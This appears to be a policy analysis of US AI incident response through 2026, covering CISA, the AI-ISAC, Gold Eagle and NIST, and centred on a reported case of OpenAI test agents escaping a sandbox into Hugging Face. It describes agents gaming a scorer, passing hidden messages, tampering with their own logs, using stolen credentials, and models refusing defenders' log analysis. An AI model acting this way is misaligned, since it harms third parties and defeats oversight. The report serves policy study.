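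The playbook also excludes what it calls AI safety, meaning risks to human life, health, property or the environment. Companies are supposed to handle those under their own procedures. If the stranded trucks were carrying insulin, the playbook would not cover the danger to patients, even though that would be the main reason for officials to get involved. An attack on an AI system that also put lives at risk would presumably still count as a security incident, but the playbook would cover only the security side.

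NIST later kept the playbook's definition for attacks on AI systems and proposed a second category for AI-induced incidents. The trucking company had no such category to report under in January 2025. It could still have emailed the JCDC, since CISA welcomes information that does not fit the checklist, but it probably would not have had the 2015 Sharing Act's protection.

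## July 2025 to mid-2026: the AI Action Plan's information-sharing center

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23, six months after CISA published its playbook. The plan calls for preparations to minimize the harm to critical services and infrastructure "if systems fail". That phrase could cover failures without an attacker, which the playbook mostly left out, such as when the trucking company's AI agent used a valid login to delete 300 dispatchers' accounts. But most of the plan's specific recommendations for emergencies concern security threats, and the best known is a center for sharing information about them.

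### What the plan recommends

The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI-ISAC, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy. The center would "promote the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors. For example, if a bank found hidden text that made its AI assistant leak files, the center could warn hospitals and power companies that used the same assistant. Homeland Security would also write guidance for companies on AI-specific weaknesses, and federal agencies would share with companies the AI vulnerabilities the agencies already knew about.

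NIST would work with AI and cybersecurity companies on standards, procedures and equipment for incident response teams. The equipment includes fly-away kits, packed sets of tools that responders carry to a victim's site.

CISA would revise the response playbooks it writes for federal agencies, which are separate from the JCDC's AI playbook. The revised playbooks would require an agency's security chief to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy official and CAISI, where appropriate. For example, if an AI assistant at the Social Security Administration began showing people each other's records, the security chief would have to talk to someone who knew how the assistant worked.

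Nothing in these passages would let anyone order a company to act. The only clear duty in them is the requirement to consult, which applies to federal officials. The AI-ISAC could receive reports and pass them on, but it could not demand a report or order a developer to withdraw a model.

The plan lists all of these items as "recommended policy actions". CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research center, notes that the plan's main items are only proposals and rely on tools the federal government already has. CyberScoop reported at the time that the plan offered no new money for the work.

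Researchers at the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) welcomed the incident-response passage. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), Janet Egan compared AI to nuclear energy, where a few major accidents undid decades of progress. Her colleague Morgan Peirce called the recommendations insufficient because agencies and companies also needed to plan and train together before an incident.

### The center that has not opened

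More than six months after the plan came out, the AI-ISAC still existed only as a draft memo. At an industry conference on February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's top cybersecurity official, called the document "a pre-decisional memo" and told reporters that officials were considering a couple of options, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He did not know of any launch date.

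Andersen did not want the government to duplicate something that companies already had. He also wanted to get the center right so that the industry would not later feel it had to build "a separate, parallel group", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Taking longer over the design could reduce the risk of duplication but make a parallel group more likely, since companies that needed to share information might not wait.

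The center does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. In July, the newest story on CyberScoop's page about the subject was still its report on Andersen's February remarks. A June executive order on AI and cybersecurity does not mention an AI-ISAC, and neither does the White House's July announcement of the clearinghouse that the order created. Officials may have made progress in private, but companies would not have been able to report an AI failure to the center.

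The memo also had to address who would run the center. Members run the existing ISACs, but the plan would put a government department in charge. Andersen spoke of finding a balance between government and industry leadership.

A center led by Homeland Security could probably warn federal agencies faster than FS-ISAC can, since FS-ISAC needs a bank's permission to pass on that bank's information. But developers might be reluctant to tell a government-run center about dangerous flaws in their own models. The Commerce Department's shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which began with a reported flaw, gave them another reason for caution.

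### The June 2026 order and Gold Eagle

While the AI-ISAC was stalled, President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a separate body, an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily. The White House (2026) launched it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle.

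The clearinghouse deals with a problem that better AI models have made worse. These models can find software flaws much faster than people can, so the companies and volunteers who maintain the software may receive more reports than they can handle. Criminals can use similar models to find the same flaws.

Suppose a security firm's AI model finds a flaw in free software that controls water pumps. Under the order, the response would go roughly like this:

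1. The firm reports the flaw to Gold Eagle. The White House worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on a platform for these reports, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.
2. The clearinghouse confirms that the flaw is real and checks whether anyone else is already scanning the same software, to avoid wasted effort.
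3. It decides how urgent the flaw is compared with all the others it has received.
4. It works with the software's maintainers on a fix and helps get the fix to the water companies.

Gold Eagle cannot make the maintainers write the fix or the water companies install it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate, not a directive for companies to fix flaws. According to the White House's announcement, the system relies on existing government authorities and resources.

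Gold Eagle does some of what an AI-ISAC might do, since it brings together AI developers and the operators of essential services. However, it deals with software flaws, most of which will involve AI only in that an AI model found them. It might accept a report of a security hole in an AI agent, but a report that the agent had misread its instructions and deleted a hospital's appointments would be of little use to it.

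The order's other provisions are also mostly voluntary for companies:

- **Testing.** Agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- **Early access.** Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
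- **Federal networks.** CISA issues binding directives, along with other guidance, to speed up the defense of civilian agencies' systems.
- **Prosecution.** The Attorney General gives priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including through AI agents.

Of the orders discussed here, only the directives could make anyone secure a system, and they apply only to the government's own systems. The order also bars interpreting its section on testing and early access as authorization for mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. This did not contradict the order, which leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, but it made the voluntary arrangement look less voluntary.

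The White House promised that Gold Eagle would handle vulnerabilities at "a speed and scale never seen before". In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said such promises were overblown, though they thought the program could help organisations decide what to fix first. For example, it could help a town water department with one technician prioritise 200 pending updates.

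CyberScoop reported that the Treasury would manage the clearinghouse, but according to SC Media, the administration had not specified at launch who would oversee daily operations, how Gold Eagle would protect sensitive data, or how it would work with CISA's existing programs. Data protection matters because a list of unrepaired flaws in the country's water and power systems would be very valuable to an attacker. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* notes that the program depends on companies trusting it enough to share what they find.

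### Whether AI needs its own center

The Information Technology ISAC (IT-ISAC), the technology industry's existing center, opposed creating a new one. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has built a separate center for phishing or custom malware. An ISAC is supposed to consider all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. Splitting off threats that involve AI could make this harder.

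The IT-ISAC also points out that the government can already share what it knows about AI threats with the existing centers over trusted channels. The centers exchange information with each other through a national council. The IT-ISAC has forums on AI threats, and each sector's center knows how an attack is likely to affect its members.

The IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a competitor, but its argument is fairly convincing when criminals use AI to do familiar things. A bank that receives a fake invoice needs much the same warning whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop that perhaps "phishing is still phishing", but that AI might also change it in some important way. The AI Action Plan is partly consistent with the IT-ISAC's argument, since it recommends using existing channels to share AI vulnerabilities.

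The argument is weaker when the AI system itself fails. Suppose an AI agent at a hospital starts cancelling surgeries. The health sector's center can warn other hospitals, but it may not know that a hotel chain and a shipping company have had similar trouble with the same model. The developer might see all three cases, and it can change the model for every customer at once. A center that included developers could therefore find the common cause sooner than several centers that each heard from one industry.

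The AI-ISAC would be built around a technology and would be the first center of its kind. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would probably help AI companies share information about threats and brief the government on what they found. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), welcomed the proposal in comments published by IAPS. He and his colleagues had earlier argued that the government needed a "nervous system" for AI threats to guide its policies and its response to a crisis.

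AI developers also lack a clear place in the current arrangement because AI is not one of the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. A report covered in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) urged the government to make it one, with CISA as the lead agency. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that he expected companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to receive the designation eventually. The designation would give them access to more federal services but would not by itself let CISA give them orders.

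Bringing developers in may not require a new organization. They could join the IT-ISAC, or the existing centers could set up a joint AI group. Either would be quicker than building a new center, provided developers agreed to report their own models' failures, which the plan does not require.

### NIST separates attacks on AI from harm caused by AI

NIST made more visible progress on its part of the plan. On May 14, 2026, it held a workshop at which M. S. Raunak, of its information technology laboratory, and Peter Cihon, of CAISI, proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) calls the first "AI cybersecurity incidents", in which someone compromises the security of an AI system. The definition comes from the JCDC playbook, including the condition that the act be "without lawful authority".

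The other category, "AI-induced incidents", covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. This includes misuse, as well as malfunctions such as a model inventing facts, encouraging a user's delusions, or finding a way to score well on a task without doing it. The category now also covers an AI agent that causes harm by deleting records it had permission to delete.

Some cases fall under both kinds of response. Raunak and Cihon list a foreign government's use of AI accounts for hacking as misuse, so it is an AI-induced incident. But the hacked company faces an ordinary cyberattack. It would look for the intruder and restore its systems, while the AI developer would need to find and close the accounts.

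NIST planned separate guidance for each category. One project would update existing cybersecurity practices to cover attacks on AI. The other would recommend how to respond to misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. The second project has much less to build on, and its focus may leave out smaller but still harmful failures, such as a chatbot giving a few hundred people bad tax advice.

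Neither project would give anyone the power to stop an AI system. NIST writes standards and guidance, which companies can generally ignore unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### Why malfunctions are harder to share

An ISAC works best when one member can send another something to block or repair. This is often possible after an attack on an AI system, but much less so after misuse or a malfunction:

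| What happened | NIST category | What a center could tell its members |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text made an AI assistant leak files | AI cybersecurity incident | The text, so that they can filter it out |
| A thief copied a model's weights | AI cybersecurity incident | How the thief got in |
| A user got past a model's safeguards to plan a biological attack | AI-induced incident (misuse) | The method, though a leak would help other attackers |
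| An AI agent misread an instruction and deleted records | AI-induced incident (malfunction) | The model's version, instructions and permissions |

The information in the last row may be hard to use. Another hospital could give the same model the same instruction and get a harmless result, or suffer the same failure after an instruction worded quite differently. The hospital could reduce the agent's permissions as a precaution, but it would have to wait for the developer to repair the model.

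Members also have different interests when an AI system malfunctions. Banks attacked by the same criminals have a common enemy, but if an AI agent fails at a hospital, the hospital and the agent's developer may each want to blame the other, and both may expect a lawsuit. If they belong to the same center, the hospital's report is partly a complaint about a fellow member. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 probably would not protect the hospital for sharing the report if the agent used only the access it had been given.

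The people in danger may not be members of the center. A developer that learns a user is planning a biological attack needs to reach the FBI and health officials quickly. Warning other AI companies is worthwhile because it could stop the user from switching to another model, but it would not find the user or prepare hospitals.

An AI-ISAC could handle some of these cases if its founders designed it for them. It could collect malfunction reports without names, as aviation safety programs do, and ask developers to report when they have fixed a problem. But the Action Plan describes the center's subject as threats to AI security, which fits attacks much better than malfunctions.

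### The sharing system loses support

The AI-ISAC would depend on laws, meetings and staff that the government was cutting back or leaving in doubt during the same period.

In March 2025, four months before the AI Action Plan, the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which had let officials and companies discuss security in private since 2006. Without CIPAC, groups that jointly advise an agency may fall under a law that generally requires them to meet in public. A power company is unlikely to describe an unrepaired weakness in public, and an AI developer would be just as reluctant to describe how its model had escaped its restrictions.

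The department introduced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026, about sixteen months later. Andersen had told reporters in February that the new framework would allow working groups on particular topics and include operators who had no clear place in the old one. Both changes could help with AI, which affects every sector. Kolasky thought it was still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on the old process.

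State and local governments lost federal support for their own center, the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), in two steps. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million a year in funding for the nonprofit that runs the MS-ISAC and a related center for election offices. CISA's funding agreement with the nonprofit ended on September 30, and the MS-ISAC began relying on membership fees, which towns with the fewest security staff were probably among the least able to pay.

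That nonprofit, the Center for Internet Security, has since started a pilot with OpenAI to help state and local governments find weaknesses and decide what to fix first. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that many local governments have fewer than five people working on security. The pilot may save these governments some time, but their help with AI-era threats then comes from a company whose own systems could cause an emergency.

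The 2015 Sharing Act and the MS-ISAC's federal funding both expired on September 30, 2025. Congress did not renew the Act until November 12, in the law that ended that autumn's government shutdown. Companies could still share information during those six weeks, but they could not count on the Act's protections. The renewal lasted only until January 30, 2026, and Congress has since kept the Act in force with short extensions. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says the latest extension, a law of September 2, 2026, runs until December 11.

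Geller reported that three dozen business groups asked Congress in November for the ten-year renewal. Short extensions are a poor basis for a new center because a company's lawyers may spend months agreeing on what it can share and with whom. An agreement they began negotiating in September might take effect after the law it relied on had expired.

The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) disputes that companies need this protection. It calls the legal obstacles to sharing "a myth", because federal antitrust officials have long accepted genuine exchanges of threat information. It argues that companies hold back because government clearinghouses rarely give them anything timely and useful, and the poor record of the government's automated sharing system supports that explanation. But the Act covers more than antitrust, and a company might still worry about other lawsuits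 or about reporters obtaining what it had shared.

CISA, the agency with the most experience running these arrangements, shrank from roughly 3,400 staff in January 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of that year. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, wrote after the June order that the administration had also forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. The Senate had not confirmed a director since Trump took office.

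The losses affected AI policy. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Daniel said that CISA would normally help the White House understand how threats were changing and how companies were responding, but that it lacked "the bench strength" to take part. The June order still gave CISA a role in the clearinghouse, the classified tests and the defense of federal networks.

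*AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that Andersen was CISA's acting director by August. The agency was hiring again in September, but it wanted general infrastructure experts instead of advisers who specialised in one sector. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," its acting chief told reporters (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Generalists may suit a technology that every sector uses. But if an AI agent started changing the chemical doses at a water plant, CISA would also need someone who knew which doses were dangerous.

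## July to October 2026: AI agents enter outside systems and the arrangement is tested

When the White House launched Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, AI agents had just spent a weekend inside the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody yet knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) calls the intrusion the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own.

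Federal cyber response had been designed mainly to deal with hackers, but in this case the intruder was an American company's product acting against the company's wishes. Based on public evidence, private companies handled nearly all of the response.

### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that OpenAI meant to keep off the open internet. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but those running on an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

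Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that no model had ever solved 198 of them. The agents rarely gave up, and instead looked for a way around the test. They left each other messages in an internal service that supplied software packages, then used previously unknown flaws in that service to get online. They found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used these and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems.

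At OpenAI's request, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI says the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions. OpenAI found no sign that this had affected the logs its monitors rely on, but investigators of a future incident could not assume that their logs were unaffected.

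| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed or acted |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet and use exposed Hugging Face logins | An OpenAI team sees some of the activity around this time |
| June 27 | Agents probe OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the package service | OpenAI takes the service offline and tells its maker the next day |
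| July 8 | A day after tests resume, agents get online again | OpenAI does not notice |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects them and removes them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack | It has already told law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Neither company knows the source |
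| July 19 | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI goes public | |

### Who noticed, and who told whom

Hugging Face found the intrusion when the language models it uses to sort security alerts flagged a pattern. Its staff closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. The attack had run over a weekend. Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

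Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models. The models refused because their safeguards did not distinguish between investigating an attack and planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. A federal response team with access to suitable models arranged in advance could have helped. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a program that gives defenders such access.

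The FBI seems to have been the first federal agency to hear of the attack. Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that it had reported the incident to law enforcement, without naming an agency. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carries a Reuters investigation, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about its agents. Hugging Face therefore contacted the FBI no later than July 20, and probably by July 16, though neither company has given the date.

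It is even less clear when CISA learned of the attack. OpenAI's report describes its dealings with Hugging Face, the package service's maker and outside security firms, but does not mention notifying any federal agency. OpenAI may have contacted one, but if so, it left that out of an account that lists other events to the minute.

Reuters' sources said that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after reading Hugging Face's announcement. But in its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the activity. OpenAI's later report helps reconcile the two accounts. A monitoring alert on July 19 showed that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI, but nothing connected them to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored elsewhere. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those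 credentials after the break-in. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained inaccuracies but would not specify them.

### Who stopped the agents

Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems but could not shut them down because it did not know where they came from. OpenAI could have shut them down but did not know it needed to, so its agents kept running for most of another week.

On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. Gruetzemacher had warned that an AI system might leave dormant copies of itself behind, but these agents did not need such copies to regain access.

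OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert at 12:03 GMT that day, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* that a company should be able to spot an AI operating inside its network and shut it down fast. OpenAI took more than a week to spot the intrusion and another five and a half hours to start shutting the test down.

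Completing the shutdown took longer. By July 23 staff had reported that every use of the research model's family was shut down, and on July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Anthropic had needed only hours to switch off its public models in June. OpenAI was just as willing and owned the machines, but its experimental versions were scattered across a research network, and a government order would not have helped it find them all.

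### Later disclosures, and how long they took

Hugging Face told the public about the break-in five days after it began. OpenAI took nine days to tell Hugging Face and ten to tell the public.

Other victims came to light more slowly. On July 9 the agents had broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief confirmed this nineteen days later, on July 28, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The agents did not breach Modal's own platform. Also on July 28, OpenAI said its models had used exposed logins to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it was notifying the services directly but did not say when it had begun.

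OpenAI's own dates show that it took about three and a half months to report one incident. On May 13, an agent in a training run used an exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file it needed. On May 26, in unrelated research, agents used other exposed logins to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site that let them reach the rest of the internet. OpenAI described both incidents in its report of August 26.

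Former officials warned in August that a federal agency could be next. One security executive put the odds of a comparable federal incident at seven in ten, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026). A milder incident had apparently already happened. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, September 25, 2026). OpenAI's August report had described no activity on government sites. If the agents accessed those sites during the July tests, the public didn't learn of it for at least eight weeks.

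Covino and colleagues distinguish the Hugging Face case from earlier incidents involving Anthropic's models. Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in an espionage campaign in November 2025, but people directed and oversaw its work. Claude Mythos Preview broke out of a sandbox, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not go on to hack another company.

Government testers had a problem similar to OpenAI's. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

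### A cyber incident, and perhaps a significant one

The Hugging Face break-in was plainly a cyber incident under PPD-41. The agents read confidential data and ran their own commands on the company's machines, and it does not matter that no person directed them. OpenAI's incident in early July would also count, since agents had taken over one of its internal services. But PPD-41 does not require companies to report incidents, and OpenAI treated that one as an internal matter.

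It is harder to say whether the break-in was significant, which depends on the likely harm to national interests such as the economy or public confidence. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, but had not tampered with the public models that its users download. OpenAI added that the agents had copied four private code repositories. This would be serious for any company, but it looks like level 2 on the severity scale, just short of significant.

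Officials would have had a better case for level 3 on July 12 if they had known about the intrusion. An unidentified intruder had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face, a platform from which companies around the world download AI models. If the intruder had altered a popular model, the result could have resembled SolarWinds, with customers installing the compromised version themselves. Nobody could rule that out until Hugging Face had finished checking. PPD-41 also lets officials rate related incidents as a group. That group would have included the Modal customer and the other accounts, but only after OpenAI had found them.

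Neither the companies nor the federal officials who spoke publicly that summer mentioned a severity rating or a Cyber UCG. That is only weak evidence that nobody formed a group, since the White House can keep one secret. The automatic trigger would have applied only if Hugging Face was on the Homeland Security secretary's unpublished list of companies where an incident could be catastrophic.

### Threat response when the source is cooperative

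Until July 20, leading the threat response would have been a familiar job for the FBI. Someone had broken into Hugging Face, an American company, and the culprit could have been a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. The company did not know which AI model the intruder was using.

OpenAI then came forward as the company responsible. It had not meant to attack anyone and was already shutting its agents down. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had acted without malice. The FBI declined to comment to Reuters, which could not establish whether the bureau had opened a formal investigation.

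Even without a criminal to pursue, the FBI could have helped by looking for other victims, making sure OpenAI kept the evidence, and checking that the agents had stopped. OpenAI did all of this itself, with help from firms it chose. It rebuilt compromised machines within days, which was sensible for security, but an outside investigator might have wanted to copy some of them first. PPD-41 leaves the agencies and the company to settle such disagreements.

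The independent review also had limits. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, which METR praised as an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked them to study only July 7 to 13, which excluded the June decision to let the test continue and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems. A federal investigator would have wanted to examine both, but without a warrant or subpoena would have needed OpenAI's cooperation.

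OpenAI was also a victim, because its agents had taken over parts of its research network. It could have asked CISA for asset response while the FBI was investigating the company. PPD-41 expects the agencies doing those two jobs to work closely together and share what they learn, so a company that feared prosecution might not tell CISA very much.

### Which company the government should defer to

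PPD-41 says responders will generally leave it to affected entities to warn other companies. Hugging Face was the obvious affected entity, but Modal's customer, the owners of the other accounts and OpenAI itself could arguably be counted as affected too.

Hugging Face knew what the agents had done in its own systems, but only OpenAI could trace where else they had been. If officials had deferred to Hugging Face, the warnings would have come from a company that could not identify all the victims. Deferring to OpenAI would have let the company responsible for the damage decide whom to tell and when. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing and, according to Axios, was seeking government approval to release its most powerful model, so it had reasons both to be open and to play down the incident.

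In practice OpenAI warned the services, apparently willingly, though its report still refers to one of them only as "Organization 1". The word "generally" in PPD-41 would have allowed officials to warn companies themselves, but only those they knew about, and their information came from OpenAI.

The September disclosure is simpler in this respect. The agent targeted a system at the Census Bureau, a federal agency, and CISA can order civilian agencies to disconnect or protect their systems. CISA still could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the agent.

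### What the existing bodies did

CISA took the clearest federal step. On August 27, the day after OpenAI published its report, the agency updated its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities with two flaws that the agents had exploited inside OpenAI, according to SecurityWeek. It set deadlines of August 30 for the flaw in the Linux operating system and September 10 for the one in the package service. A binding directive, which CISA (2026) cites in its catalog bulletins, makes the catalog mandatory for civilian agencies, but it is only advisory for everyone else.

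The agents had first used the package service flaw on July 9, seven weeks earlier. OpenAI reported the flaws it found directly to the software's maker, which is normal practice and lets the maker prepare a fix before criminals learn of the problem. Gold Eagle existed to coordinate this sort of work, but OpenAI does not mention using it. The companies' disclosures also do not mention any help from the JCDC or CAISI.

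That may partly reflect the state of CISA. In May, an industry source told Axios that staff cuts and doubts about the agency's future made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. Two other sources said CISA was playing a secondary role in the administration's response to hacking by advanced models. Hugging Face went to law enforcement and hired outside specialists, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike.

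At least one sharing center played its usual role of telling members what an incident might mean for them. OT-ISAC, whose members run industrial equipment, did this in *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident*. The center is based in Singapore, so its work is an example of the ISAC model but not of the American arrangement.

State officials pressed OpenAI harder for information. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to the company in early August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 24, according to a CyberScoop article on the technical report (Otto, 2026). The subpoena could compel OpenAI to hand over information, which PPD-41 cannot do, but it came five weeks after the agents had stopped.

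### The case that coordination was enough

Hugging Face and OpenAI dealt with the incident without a federal order, and the known damage was modest. Hugging Face ejected the agents within days. OpenAI stopped the test, shut down the research model and everything derived from it, and published an unusually detailed account. OpenAI may well have done more than an official with the power to order a shutdown would have asked.

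Such an official would also not have known whom to send the order to. Until July 20 neither company knew that the agents in Hugging Face's systems were OpenAI's, and by then OpenAI had begun stopping them. A faster investigation would have helped that week, unlike a power to give orders.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the administration's approach at the Black Hat security conference on August 4. He wanted a "network of connections" between government and industry that could adapt to a breach as it happened, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He argued that regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. Most of the security experts who spoke to Nextgov/FCW at the same event thought familiar defenses still applied, because the agents had stolen passwords and moved between connected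 machines much as human hackers do. Leslie Nielsen, the security chief of Mimecast, described an agent as "just a fast hacker."

But the experts' point is about defending a network, whereas OpenAI failed to control its own agents. The connections that Cairncross described also played little visible part in July. The two companies made the crucial connection themselves, with some luck. Hugging Face was good at detecting AI intruders and chose to publish what it had found, and OpenAI happened to be a customer and got in touch. A small firm without Hugging Face's expertise might have blamed ordinary criminals or never noticed the agents.

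### The case that it depended on what companies chose to tell

OpenAI had two chances to prevent the attack. On June 27, responders linked the alert to the test and saw that agents were using the package service to pass messages, but they advised that the test could continue. On July 5, they found that agents had taken over the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests two days later, and within another day the agents were back online with a new message board. The company concedes that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

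An outside authority could also have made the most difference at those moments. An official who knew on July 6 what OpenAI's responders knew could have asked the company to keep the tests off, or ordered it to if the law allowed. But no federal rule required OpenAI to tell anyone, since, as Covino and colleagues point out, there are no federal reporting requirements for AI models that a company uses only internally. They also doubt that the incident was serious enough to trigger the state laws that do require reports.

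CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) suggests that there are more cases like it. The paper cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been "happening for a while", and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who said that companies feel more pressure to disclose when they have harmed somebody else. An escape that stays inside a company's own network can remain secret. The paper calls for mandatory reporting that covers internal models, and for expanding the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to include AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. The disclosures of August and September, which came after publication, fit its suggestion of more cases fairly well.

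This is the stronger reading of the July events, but it mainly supports a duty to report. Justifying a power to order shutdowns would require an emergency in which officials knew what to stop and the company refused, and OpenAI did not refuse.

### What Congress heard

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was at the Capitol on July 29 to meet lawmakers. The next day Branch (2026), of the consumer group Public Citizen, complained in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the incident had produced neither significant oversight by Congress nor a full response from the executive branch. Branch particularly wanted to know what had happened between the time Hugging Face repelled the agents and the time OpenAI found out. OpenAI's report only partly answers this. It describes the July 19 attack in detail, but its table of key events has no entries for the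 five days before.

Covino and colleagues drew up questions for Congress to ask. The August report answers some of them. For example, it shows that OpenAI had not identified the breach before Hugging Face did. It does not establish whether OpenAI had rules in July for reporting such an incident to the government, or whether staff followed them. It also does not help answer the questions for the rest of the industry, including how often agents at other companies had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year and how many of those events the companies had disclosed.

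Later in the year, Nick Leiserson, who heads the cybersecurity center at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told two House Oversight subcommittees that "we need Congressional leadership to shore up our institutions". *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026) illustrates the problems with three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage. Leiserson emphasized institutions, whereas Cairncross hoped that connections between government and industry would adapt as needed. CISA's small public role in July gives some support to Leiserson's view.

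Meanwhile, OpenAI rewrote its own procedures. It now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and it expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company estimates that this monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they reached Hugging Face. The new rules will also specify who inside OpenAI can stop a test and who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". OpenAI's description of the rules does not mention telling the government.

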